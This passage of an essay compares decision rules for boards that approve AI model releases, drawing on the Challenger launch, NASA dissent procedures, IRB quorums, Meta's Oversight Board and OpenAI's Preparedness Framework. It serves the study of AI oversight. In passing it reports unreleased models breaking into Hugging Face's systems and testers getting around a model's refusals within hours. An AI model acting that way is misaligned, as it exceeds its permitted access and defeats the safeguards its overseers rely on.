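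Reinartz had already decided not to raise the disagreement with Aldrich. The next morning he and Mulloy told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the discussion had resolved it. Lucas testified that he understood there was "a unanimous position" between Thiokol and Marshall. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director never heard about the engineers' objections. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

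Thiokol had a near-veto over the launch, but its managers gave it up, and the commission concluded that they did so to accommodate a major customer. An officer's veto would most naturally have gone to Lund, who changed his position within about half an hour. A veto for every engineer in the meeting would probably have prevented the launch, since Boisjoly and Thompson had strongly opposed it, but they would still have had to use their vetoes against their own managers and the company's customer.

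Any veto that required proof would have failed too. When NASA's staff asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't, because he had been trying to get the necessary data since October. Lund testified that Thiokol normally had to show that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The people on the call had reversed the usual burden of proof without announcing it.

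A separate dispute the next morning illustrates the difference between withholding approval and objecting. Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, worried that ice on the launch pad could break loose and damage the orbiter. One of its vice presidents told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich did not take this as a request to stop, and the countdown continued. Rockwell's answer would have stopped the launch if every contractor had been required to say yes, but under a rule that let any contractor veto the launch, Rockwell would have had to say no. The commission found Rockwell's recommendation ambiguous but still criticised NASA for appearing to require proof of danger. It also found that the ice did not cause the accident.

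Thiokol's managers reached unanimity by not polling the people who disagreed. An AI company could do the same without breaking its own rules. If the staff who tested a model have no vote on the review board, the board can approve the model unanimously even if every tester opposes the release. When only one person has noticed a danger, a unanimity rule protects against it only if that person has a vote. The charter should therefore name the voters before a dispute begins, and the board should record each vote. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* reported that Rogers wanted people to take stands and NASA to record them.

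### NASA's formal dissent procedure

NASA later created a way for one person to force a review of a decision. It also appointed technical authorities, who oversee programmes independently of the managers running them. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* trace these posts to the investigation of a second accident, the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Separate authorities cover engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical matters.

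The Challenger report shows why independence matters. After an O-ring problem in 1985, Mulloy placed a constraint on further launches, then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last one. Neither Aldrich nor Moore knew about the constraint or the waivers. A restriction offers little protection if the manager responsible for the launch schedule can lift it without telling anyone above him.

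Not every disagreement counts as a formal dissent. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, written for an earlier version of the rules, requires the person to have a sound rationale, consider the matter important enough for higher management to review and decide, and specifically ask for the dissent to be recorded and resolved. Someone who thinks "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it" does not qualify. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQ’s*, the dissenter must believe that changing the decision would be for the good of NASA, which can include the safety or success of a mission.

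The procedure is still part of NASA's governance. NASA renamed it "Formal Dissent" in 2020 and clarified parts of technical authority in 2023, according to the change log in its governance handbook (NASA, 2023). In a letter to its centres, NASA says that staff must report each dissent at least two levels of management above the original decision, and that each centre must keep a list of dissents and their status. The letter also assigns the technical authorities to run the process.

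If NASA had applied that requirement to Marshall's decision in 1986, the objection should have reached both Aldrich and Moore. But the procedure begins only when someone asks for it, and Boisjoly stayed silent when Reinartz invited objections. He also worked for a contractor, so a NASA employee might have had to file the dissent for him. The technical authorities, if they stay independent, could help by asking engineers directly. NASA's safety panel still considers their independence a concern as the agency relies more on commercial companies, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026).

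Higher management can reject a formal dissent, but not a veto, so a dissenter at an AI company can't hold out indefinitely for concessions. If any evaluator or board member can file a dissent, executives also can't avoid objections just by appointing an agreeable head of safety. However, the company would have to hold the release until a senior executive had answered the dissent in writing. Otherwise, the model could be public before anyone with the power to stop it had read the objection.

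## Majority voting

Under majority rule, a board can decide even if some members object. A lone member of a seven-member board can't stop a release, and the chair normally has one vote like everyone else.

### The case for counting votes

A majority vote can settle a question the same day. If seven members must each answer yes or no, one side gets at least four votes, whereas a board that seeks consensus may have to keep negotiating as long as someone objects. Speed matters most in an emergency, such as when a company has only hours to decide whether to withdraw a model that criminals are misusing.

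Voting also gives members equal formal weight, so an evaluator's vote counts as much as a vice president's, even if the vice president does most of the talking. On a seven-member board, one vote changes the result only if the other six split three to three, so a member can't demand extra staff in return for her approval when the others already agree, as she could with a veto. An executive who wants a risky model released has to persuade four members, and the chair has only one vote. If members judge independently and are right more often than not, a majority is also more likely to be right than a typical member, a result known as the Condorcet jury theorem.

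A vote also produces a count, so the minutes can show how many members voted against a model as well as whether the board approved it. If the vote was four to three, the directors can ask the three what worried them. The count doesn't show how sure each member was, however. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* notes that yes-or-no votes may not capture members' uncertainty on the committees of outside experts that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on cancer drugs. Members of those committees explain their positions after voting, and an AI company could ask its board members to do so in writing.

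### Which majority

A majority can be a share of the votes cast, of the members present or of the whole board. Suppose eight of a board's nine members meet to decide whether to release a new model. Four vote for release, two vote against and two abstain. Release has a majority of the votes cast, but not of the members present or of the whole board.

| Votes needed for release | Number | Result with four in favour |
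|---|---|---|
| More than half of the votes cast | 4 of 6 | approved |
| At least two thirds of the votes cast | 4 of 6 | approved |
| More than half of the members present | 5 of 8 | not approved |
| More than half of all members | 5 of 9 | not approved |
| At least two thirds of all members | 6 of 9 | not approved |

Here, the model would be released under a rule requiring two thirds of the votes cast but not under one requiring a simple majority of the members present, even though a two-thirds majority sounds stricter. If a company tells the public only that its board needs a two-thirds majority, outsiders can't work out how many people have to agree.

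If a board counts only the votes cast, one yes can approve a model when everyone else abstains. If the threshold is a share of all members, an absence has the same effect as a no vote. A product manager then gains nothing by calling the meeting while opponents are on holiday, but illness can delay a safe release.

An even split defeats any motion that needs more than half of the votes, so the wording of the motion can decide the outcome. With four votes on each side, a motion to release the model fails, and so does a motion to block it. The board can avoid this problem by always voting on whether to release.

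A qualified majority is a compromise between simple majority and unanimity. It suits a board that considers a wrongful release worse than a wrongful block but doesn't want to give each member a veto. But it shouldn't apply the same threshold to every motion. If a nine-member board needed six votes to withdraw a model already on sale, four members could keep a dangerous product available.

### Research ethics boards

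In the United States, the institutional review boards (IRBs) of universities and hospitals follow detailed federal rules. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an AI ethics board could act as an IRB for model releases, with a broader remit than protecting human subjects.

An institutional review board (IRB) must have at least five members with varying backgrounds. They must include a scientist, a nonscientist and someone with no other affiliation to the institution, according to *What's in a Quorum* from the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences. Except in expedited reviews, the board must meet with a majority of its members present, including at least one whose main concerns are nonscientific. It can approve a study only if a majority of those present vote for it. *Quorum* (2025), training material from the University of California San Diego, quotes this rule and notes that the FDA's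 regulation matches the one for federally supported research.

The federal minimum is not very demanding. On a five-member board, three members make a quorum and two of them can approve a study.

A member who abstains makes approval harder, but one who withdraws because of a conflict of interest can make it easier. Under UAMS's *IRB Policy 3.2 Quorum* (2025), a member who withdraws for this reason no longer counts towards the quorum, and the board can't vote without a quorum. If six members of a nine-member board attend, approval needs four votes. If one then withdraws, the remaining five are still a quorum, and three votes are enough. If a second withdraws, the board can't vote. An AI company whose board members helped build the models they review could often lose its quorum this way, so it would need enough members without conflicts.

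The board can't vote unless a nonscientist is present, although the other members can outvote that person every time. A company could similarly require someone from outside engineering and product management to attend, so that the people who built a model couldn't meet alone and approve it. UAMS also postpones a study if nobody present has the right background to review research on that type of participant. An AI board could likewise postpone its decision on a model that might help people make pathogens if no biologist is present.

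### The one-way override

Officials of an institution may reject a study that its IRB has approved, but they may not approve a study without the IRB's approval. eCFR's *§ 56.112 Review by institution* sets out this rule for research regulated by the FDA. The rule also appears in the Common Rule, a policy that many federal agencies share. The Social Security Administration's version is *§ 431.112. Review by Institution*.

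Under this rule, an AI model would need approval from both the board and the chief executive before release. If the board voted five to two for release, the chief executive could still hold the model back. If it voted four to three against, she could ask the team to add safeguards and resubmit the model, but she couldn't release it herself. She also couldn't release it if the vote tied, the board lacked a quorum or the review was unfinished, because the board would not have approved it.

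The asymmetry makes a wrongful release less likely and a wrongful block more likely, since a safe model has to get past both the board and the executive. It makes most sense if executives are more likely to be too eager to release than too cautious. An executive who holds back a product her board has approved gives up revenue, so she probably has a serious reason, whereas one who overrules a refusal may just be trying to meet a launch date.

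The FDA isn't bound by its advisory committees' votes, and it has overruled votes against approval more often than votes in favour. Daval and colleagues compared committee votes with the agency's decisions from 2010 to 2021 in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. According to a summary by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals (*FDA follows most adcomm recommendations*), the agency followed 142 of 147 votes in favour of a drug's initial approval (97%), but only 40 of 60 votes against (67%). Under a one-way override, the FDA could still have rejected a drug after a positive vote, but it couldn't have approved one after a negative vote unless the committee changed its mind.

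Some of those approvals may have been right, since many came years after the vote, when new evidence may have emerged. But under a one-way override, the board can still consider new evidence and vote again. In most cases where the FDA approved a drug after a negative vote, it did not reconvene its advisers first.

Federal law requires research institutions to follow the override, but an AI company that copied it could repeal its own version. Executives could also resubmit the same model every week until enough members gave in or missed a meeting. The board could prevent this by requiring new evidence or safeguards before it voted again.

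### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board decides whether particular posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads should stay up. Under its current bylaws, each standard case goes to a panel of five members (Oversight Board, 2025). Staff choose the panel at random, as far as availability and eligibility allow, with at least one member from the region the post mainly affects. All five must take part, and none may abstain. If one can't attend, staff must reschedule the meeting or replace that person.

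Under the Oversight Board's charter (2023), panels should try for consensus first and decide by majority if they fail. All five members vote, so a majority is at least three, and a panel can't tie between upholding and overturning Meta's decision. A panel that can't agree includes the dissenting views in its written decision, which is public, but the board doesn't publish the panel members' names.

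The whole board sees each standard decision in draft and can send it to a new panel by majority vote. The bylaws define a majority as more than half of the members present, while the charter requires a majority of the entire board for this step. If 11 members of a 21-member board met, they could order a new review with six votes under the bylaws but would need all 11 under the charter. The charter takes precedence if the two conflict.

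The board uses a simple majority for most other business too. Its case selection committee aims for consensus but needs only a simple majority to assign a case to a panel, according to the Oversight Board's *Rulebook for Case Reviews and Policy Guidance* (2024). A two-thirds vote is needed to remove a member or amend the bylaws article on the board's procedures. This makes it harder for a narrow majority to remove its opponents or rewrite the rules in its favour.

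A decision about a post binds Meta unless carrying it out could violate the law, and Meta has seven days to act. Meta must also look for identical posts in a similar context and act on them if it has the technical and operational capacity. According to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, expedited decisions also bind Meta, as do summary decisions, which cover cases where Meta has already reversed its original decision.

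The board can order Meta to restore a post, but its recommendations and opinions about policy, including the policy under which staff removed the post, aren't binding. Meta only has to respond to them publicly within 60 days. The charter also gives the board no power to stop Meta from releasing an AI model. An AI company could copy the five-member panels but give them only advisory power.

### Who chooses the voters

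A company that appoints the members of its review board can often decide the result in advance. Under majority rule, it needs only four reliable supporters on a board of seven. It can also add seats without breaking the voting rule. If a board opposes a release by four votes to three, adding two members who favour it can change the result to five to four for release.

The IRB rules offer limited protection against this because they require only one member from outside the institution. On a five-member board, the other four can all be employees. The outsider can raise an objection the others would prefer to avoid, but can't win a vote alone.

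The Oversight Board has stronger safeguards. Meta chose the first co-chairs and then selected the other original members jointly with them. New members now need the support of a majority of the board. The trustees, who manage both the trust that funds the board and the company that runs it, then formally appoint them. The trustees can remove a member for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how that member decided a case.

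Meta still appoints the trustees and pays for the trust. Quartz reported that Meta had agreed to fund the board through 2028 (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*). Meta can't take back money already in the trust, because its grants are irrevocable, but the board depends on Meta for its later budgets. A member who doesn't fear dismissal might still worry about whether the board will survive.

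Random panels make the company's control over decisions less certain. Suppose 12 of a board's 20 members reliably support the company. They would win every vote of the full board but would have a majority on only about 70% of randomly chosen five-member panels. If only eight members supported the company, they would lose every full-board vote but still have a majority on about 30% of panels. Random selection therefore helps most when the company already controls the board. A full-board review can correct some of the odd results that random selection produces.

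An AI company could adopt several of these safeguards for an internal board, such as fixing the number of seats and letting existing members approve new ones. Protecting the members' careers would be harder. A company can promise not to remove a member because of how she voted, but her manager still decides on her next promotion.

### The order of voting

Members who vote aloud one after another can influence each other. In 1999, the chair of an FDA advisory committee went around the table for votes on the painkiller rofecoxib, later known as Vioxx. The first doctor he called on replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question."

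*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2021) examines what happened when the FDA changed how its advisory committees vote. Until mid-2007, members voted in turn, explaining their votes as they went. From 1 August 2007, they voted simultaneously by pressing electronic buttons, and stated and explained their votes only after voting had closed. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) points out that the vote was still public.

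Newham and Midjord collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. Under sequential voting, 48% of the questions ended in a unanimous vote, compared with 29% under simultaneous voting. Because the simultaneous votes came later and might have been on more controversial questions, they also built a statistical model, which assumes that every member has some private evidence about the drug and that some members also take account of the votes they have heard. They used the simultaneous votes to help estimate how members decide without hearing each other, and the order of the sequential votes to estimate how much earlier votes influenced later ones.

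They estimate that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, and that about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, meaning the member would have voted the other way without hearing the earlier votes. With about 13 votes on each question, that is roughly one changed vote per question. The average majority under sequential voting was 87%, so one vote would seldom have changed which side won. But it could have made a vote with one dissenter unanimous, and the FDA would not have known that anyone disagreed.

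Temporary members were more likely than regular members to take earlier votes into account (55% versus 38%). If the same is true inside companies, an executive who fills empty seats with temporary members for a single case may get a board that is easier to lead.

*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* suggests that the new procedure also changed the discussion before the vote. The study covers 563 meetings and 1,091 questions from 1999 to 2016. The share of unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%. After adjusting for differences in the products, questions and committee members, the estimated fall was from 44.5% to 32.1%.

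The study measured the breadth of each discussion with software that places words with similar meanings close together, calculating how far apart the words in the transcript were. Discussions became broader after the change, and this accounted for slightly more than half of the fall in unanimity. Members also shared the speaking time more equally and directed more of their questions to each other. The proposed explanation is that members who vote simultaneously can't learn each other's views by hearing earlier votes, so they need to ask beforehand.

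The committees' recommendations may have improved as well. Under the old procedure, six of the 70 drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved (8.6%) later left the market for safety or efficacy reasons, compared with five of 145 (3.4%) under the new one. The committees recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so they didn't become stricter.

The evidence about recommendations is weaker than the evidence about unanimity. If three fewer of the earlier drugs had left the market, the two rates would have been nearly equal. The raw counts also aren't adjusted for the shorter time in which problems with newer drugs could emerge. The whole study compares the periods before and after the change, with no control group of committees that kept the old procedure, so anything else that changed at the FDA around 2007 could have contributed. The Newham and Midjord study is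 less affected by this problem because it also uses the order in which members voted.

Members can still influence each other before a simultaneous vote. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* looked at meetings of one FDA device panel from 1997 to 2005 in which at least one member had voted against the majority. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority. This was true even in meetings with simultaneous voting, although the evidence there was weaker (*P* = 0.045). One explanation is that the first speakers tend to set the majority view, so dissenters are more likely to be among the later speakers.

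Members of an AI company's board may be more easily swayed by the people who speak first than the FDA's outside experts are, because some of them work for those people. A secure electronic vote that reveals everyone's answer at once would cost the company almost nothing. The company should tell members about the procedure before the discussion starts, since they have more reason to question each other if they know they won't hear any votes before casting their own. The chair could also call on the most junior members first and vary the speaking order between cases.

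## Decision by a chair or an executive

A company can let one person decide instead of holding a vote. That person may be the review board's chair, who rules after hearing the members, or an executive who receives the board's advice. OpenAI uses both. The chair of its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) decides what the group recommends, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to release a model.

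### The case for one decider

One person can decide as soon as she has read the evidence. A board can vote quickly once it meets, but it first has to assemble a quorum and agree on the wording of the motion. That delay could matter if criminals were misusing a model that hospitals also depend on, because the company might have only hours to choose between withdrawing the model, restricting it and trying to fix it while it runs.

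Some emergencies can be handled without a senior decider. Under the procedure in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This works because pausing a training run is a reasonably safe default. A single decider is more useful when every option could do serious harm.

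When one person decides, there can also be no tied votes or missing quorum, and no group of members can block a decision by refusing to agree. That person can still put off a decision, so the company needs a default for when that happens.

A chair or executive can also consider how strong an objection is. A majority vote gives a mild preference the same weight as a well-documented warning. If the possible harm is large enough, an objection can justify a short delay even when the objector is probably wrong. An executive can act on such an objection without giving every board member a permanent veto.

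Advisers may also speak more freely when nobody needs their votes. Unlike a member with a veto, an adviser can't withhold approval to win concessions. She can also tell the executive that she sees a 5% chance of disaster, which a yes-or-no vote would hide. She may still exaggerate if she expects the executive to discount what she says, and an executive who suspects this will discount it further. So candid advice depends on the executive taking moderate warnings seriously.

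Finally, when one executive decides, everyone in the company knows who is responsible. After a four-to-three vote, each member of the majority can say that three colleagues agreed. An executive who decides alone can't do that, which gives her a reason to read the reports carefully. She can still say she followed her advisers, but she can't claim that they made the decision.

### Who decides at OpenAI

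The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" threshold in any of them needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

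Under Appendix B of the framework, the SAG's chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG". The appendix sets no quorum or voting threshold. The members could vote if the chair wanted them to, but the framework requires only the chair's decision. "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members and the chair. Members serve for one year, and the leadership may reappoint them. OpenAI expects the role of chair to rotate.

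The SAG itself approves the threat models, which are accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. It also makes the "final determination" when staff are unsure whether the framework covers a model. If the SAG decides that it doesn't, the model doesn't need these reviews. However, Appendix B gives the leadership "all final decisions", so it's unclear whether the SAG's determination would stand if the chief executive disagreed.

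OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only advises on releases. The leadership can decide without its participation, so the SAG, in OpenAI's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'", meaning to hold up a decision by prolonging the debate.

That rule prevents stalling, but it also lets the leadership decide before the SAG has said anything, although the framework separately makes the SAG responsible for reviewing every release it covers. OpenAI could have prevented stalling and still guaranteed the group a chance to comment by setting a deadline, say five working days, and letting the leadership go ahead if the group missed it.

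Changes to the framework also go through the standard process. The SAG reviews them and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. The people whom the framework is supposed to constrain can therefore rewrite it, unless the directors step in.

### A model with disputed safeguards

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, to learn what an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards. The scores pass a level that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed a threshold.

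The staff send these results to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by outside specialists. In this example, it concludes that the model has reached High.

A Safeguards Report then lists the ways someone could use the model to cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work and the remaining risk. The product team has trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and set up monitoring to catch users who get around the refusals. Testers found a way around the refusals within a few hours. The team replies that the monitoring would catch anyone who tried this at scale.

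OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can recommend release, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger ones or a more limited release. Suppose the SAG has seven members, and four think the monitoring is too slow while the chair and two others are satisfied. Under majority voting, the SAG would find the safeguards insufficient, but under OpenAI's rules the chair can still recommend release.

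If the chair sides with the four, the SAG might recommend releasing the model only to verified security firms until the monitoring improves. Under the framework, the group should keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours a restricted release over a long delay when either would make the model safe enough.

The case then goes to the chief executive, who can accept the recommendation, release the model more widely or hold it back. She can also delegate the decision, and the framework doesn't restrict whom she may choose. Her choice could change the outcome, because the head of safety and the head of sales might decide the same case very differently.

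Under the framework, a model at the High threshold must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the SAG assesses whether they do. But the leadership makes the final decision on every SAG recommendation and can accept any remaining risk. The most natural reading is that the chief executive may reject the SAG's assessment, conclude that the safeguards are good enough, and release a model the SAG considers unsafe. Because of the standard, she would still have to defend the safeguards as sufficient and could not openly admit that they were inadequate.

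The chief executive may also not know how divided the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) was. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, but its framework doesn't require a count of members' views or a record of dissent. If the chair recommended release and left out members' objections, the chief executive could approve the model without learning that most of the group opposed it. Before the Challenger launch, senior officials similarly never heard about the engineers' objections.

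Employees can find out part of this by requesting a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, except for highly sensitive information, but the summary might not mention the disagreement either. They may also report suspected violations of the framework, but a chief executive who overrules the SAG hasn't violated it.

Finally, the directors' Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports from the leadership, and the Board may reverse a decision or order a different course of action "where necessary". The framework doesn't require directors to approve a release beforehand, so the chief executive's decision stands unless they act. If they reverse it after the launch, the company can stop serving the model but can't undo an attack someone has already carried out with it.

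### OpenAI's rules from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI created the SAG and a dedicated Preparedness team in the framework's first version, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Sumability's *OpenAI Forms Safety Board to Assess AI Risks, Can Veto Risky Systems*, a brief digest of news coverage, adds that recommendations went to the leadership and the directors at the same time. The directors held the veto, although the headline suggests that the SAG did.

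If that digest is accurate, version 2 of the framework no longer commits OpenAI to sending the directors every recommendation. Receiving them all lets directors see at once when the chief executive departs from one. Under version 2, recommendations go to the leadership, while the directors' committee has "visibility into processes" and can ask for reports. OpenAI may still send the directors every recommendation.

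OpenAI's descriptions of the SAG have also varied. In an update prepared for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) said it had established the group to provide "structured oversight and decision making". Two months later, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) said that the SAG's guidance goes to the leadership "for final decisions". A reader of only the February description could reasonably have concluded that the SAG could block a release.

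In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers much smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage, but it doesn't create a new decision-maker. It refers readers to Appendix B for details of how OpenAI governs releases. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

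| Document | The SAG | Decision to release | The directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, first version (December 2023) | sends recommendations to leadership and directors together, according to Sumability | the leadership | can override |
| Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | sends recommendations to leadership, which can decide without it | chief executive or a delegate | committee can review; Board can reverse |
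| Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | its recommendations inform the written justification for accepting a risk | no new decider; refers to Appendix B of version 2 | OpenAI Ireland's board oversees risks for EU purposes |

OpenAI Ireland Limited is the legal provider of OpenAI's most powerful models in the EU, and its directors oversee the risks there. The Frontier Governance Framework doesn't specify whether they could stop a European release that the chief executive had approved in the United States. It does require OpenAI to present material changes in the framework to these directors and to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", and to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days.

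In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. By then, unreleased OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests had suggested that another model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the plan as a rewrite of the company's main security document, most of which dated from 2023.

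OpenAI was still applying the existing framework on 1 September, when it designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*. Version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. With the update unfinished, the chief executive or a delegate therefore had to judge, under Appendix B, whether Astra's safeguards were good enough.

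Later in September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. By 18 November it had described a process with one safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and another before external release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee.

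"May" sounds weaker than the wording in version 2, which makes the SAG responsible for reviewing every covered release. But the new process also covers training and internal use, so OpenAI could have meant only that not every determination needs the SAG. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a third version of the framework by that date. If it hasn't, the rules in Appendix B still apply, including the one that lets the leadership decide without the SAG.

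### An executive who also answers for revenue

One objection to letting a chief executive decide is that she is a poor judge of whether to delay her own company's product. A delay reduces revenue, and she has to explain the loss to investors. The harm from a dangerous release is uncertain, and much of it would fall on people outside the company.

This can distort her decision even if she is honest and calculates carefully. Suppose again that a month's delay costs $10 million and a dangerous release does $10 billion of harm, of which the company would bear only $1 billion, through lawsuits and lost customers. If she counts everyone's losses, she should hold the model back when the chance of disaster exceeds about 0.1%. If she counts only the company's losses, she will hold it back only when the chance exceeds about 1%, which is ten times as much risk.

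California has made a broader accusation against OpenAI in court. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta referred to an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This is one side's claim in a lawsuit, and it concerns the company's culture rather than any particular decision by its chief executive.

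OpenAI's leaders have, however, accepted delays to its research. In 2026 the company paused some reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer and later held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI reported that stricter security caused "great cost and delays" to its research. These decisions followed a serious and very public incident, so it's hard to know what OpenAI's leaders would have done without one. In its August account of the pauses, OpenAI also didn't say who had ordered them or what the SAG had recommended, so it's unclear whether the SAG's advice made a difference.

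The leadership's power over appointments adds to the problem. An executive needs several reliable supporters to control a board that votes by majority, but only one to control the SAG, because OpenAI's rules let the chair decide the group's recommendation even if every other member disagrees. Members serve one-year terms, so the executive could also replace the whole SAG within a year without dismissing anyone.

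Members know this too, so someone who hopes for reappointment may save her objections for the worst cases. The chief executive may then take the absence of objections as evidence that most models are safe. Longer terms without reappointment would remove that pressure, but they would also bring in fewer of the fresh perspectives that OpenAI wants from regular turnover. Members would still be OpenAI leaders with careers in the company.

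Leaders can affect the evidence as well as the advisers. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Whichever account is right, an advisory group could keep all its formal powers while losing the specialists who tell it what a model can do. Opinions from independent experts would help, and the framework allows the SAG to ask for them but does not require it.

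### Whether directors can correct the decision

Defenders of a single decider can reply that someone else can overrule her. At OpenAI the directors have that power, and they don't depend on her for promotion. This arrangement keeps routine decisions fast and saves the directors' time for the cases that need it.

This reply works only if the directors learn of the leadership's decisions in time to act. They can require reports, but under the framework those reports come from the leadership, whose decisions the directors are supposed to check. The directors also have more decisions to follow than they once did. OpenAI justified its greater use of automated testing partly by saying that it could develop and deploy better models more often than ever.

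Outside evaluators could give the directors another source of information. OpenAI has signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. METR, for instance, will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. ITPro reported that these evaluators would have access to internal models, training data and discussions with the responsible researchers. The directors could learn from the evaluators' reports about a problem that the executives had played down, but the evaluators won't decide whether OpenAI releases a model.

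The directors' power also works in both directions, unlike the one-way override that applies to research ethics boards. OpenAI's directors can reverse any decision, so they could release a model that the chief executive wanted to hold back as easily as they could block one that the chief executive wanted to release. Directors ordinarily have this power.

A company could leave the decision to its directors or one of their committees, as Naver does. No one would then have to alert the directors to a problem, but a group that meets only occasionally would have to approve every important model. As a compromise, the chief executive could release models her advisers recommended but would need the directors' approval to release any they advised against.

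This compromise would keep most decisions quick and ensure that the directors heard about the cases most likely to go wrong. The advisers would need a deadline, or they could hold up a release by not making a recommendation. The chief executive would also have more reason to appoint a compliant chair, because an unfavourable recommendation would now delay her, so the compromise would work better if the directors appointed the chair.

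### Requiring two signatures

A company can also limit a single decider by requiring a second person's approval. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Stelling and colleagues assessed, deployment questions went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, though naming two people doesn't alone determine how much power each has.

If the chief executive and the officer must both approve a release, either can stop it, which makes this a unanimity rule for a board of two. If the chief executive's view prevails when they disagree, the officer is only an adviser. If the policy doesn't say how to resolve a disagreement, the result depends on whether the company's default is to delay the release or go ahead.

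A strict two-signature rule keeps some advantages of a single decider. The company needs no quorum, and everyone knows which two people are responsible. It also prevents a chief executive who misjudges a risk, or feels pressure to launch before a competitor, from releasing the model alone. The officer could demand concessions in return for signing, but the chief executive would have to bargain with only one person.

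The second signature is a weak check if the chief executive can dismiss the officer for withholding it, or can get someone else to sign, as reportedly happened before the Challenger launch. A company that wants a stronger one should decide in advance who can sign in the officer's absence and require the directors' consent to remove the officer.

Requiring two signatures can also make each signer less careful. The chief executive may assume that the officer has studied the safeguards, while the officer assumes that the chief executive would never approve anything seriously dangerous. Giving them different questions to answer would make this less likely. The officer could certify that the safeguards meet the company's standard, and the chief executive could then decide whether the release is worth the remaining risk.

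OpenAI could adopt this by requiring the SAG chair's signature on each release. The chief executive could still hold back any model but could no longer release one that the chair considered unsafe. The other SAG members would gain nothing directly, since the chair could still sign despite their objections.

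## How each rule changes the chance of releasing an unsafe model

Requiring a second signature makes a board less likely to release an unsafe model, but also less likely to release a safe one. Each decision rule strikes a different balance between two errors, releasing an unsafe model and blocking a safe one. If we assume how often reviewers are right, we can calculate the probability of each error.

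### Seven members and one model

Suppose a board has seven members who judge each model independently. Each member objects to an unsafe model with probability 0.7 and to a safe one with probability 0.2. These numbers are invented, but the method works with any others.

If each of *n* members objects with probability *p*, the binomial formula gives the chance that exactly *j* of them object:

P(*j*) = [*n*! / (*j*! (*n* − *j*)!)] × *p*ʲ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ

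The part in square brackets counts the ways to pick *j* objectors from *n* members, and the rest is the probability of each way. For example, there are 35 ways to pick three objectors from seven, so exactly three members object to an unsafe model with probability 35 × 0.7³ × 0.3⁴, or 9.7%. Under majority rule, the board releases an unsafe model if three or fewer members object. Adding the chances of zero, one, two and three objections gives 12.6%.

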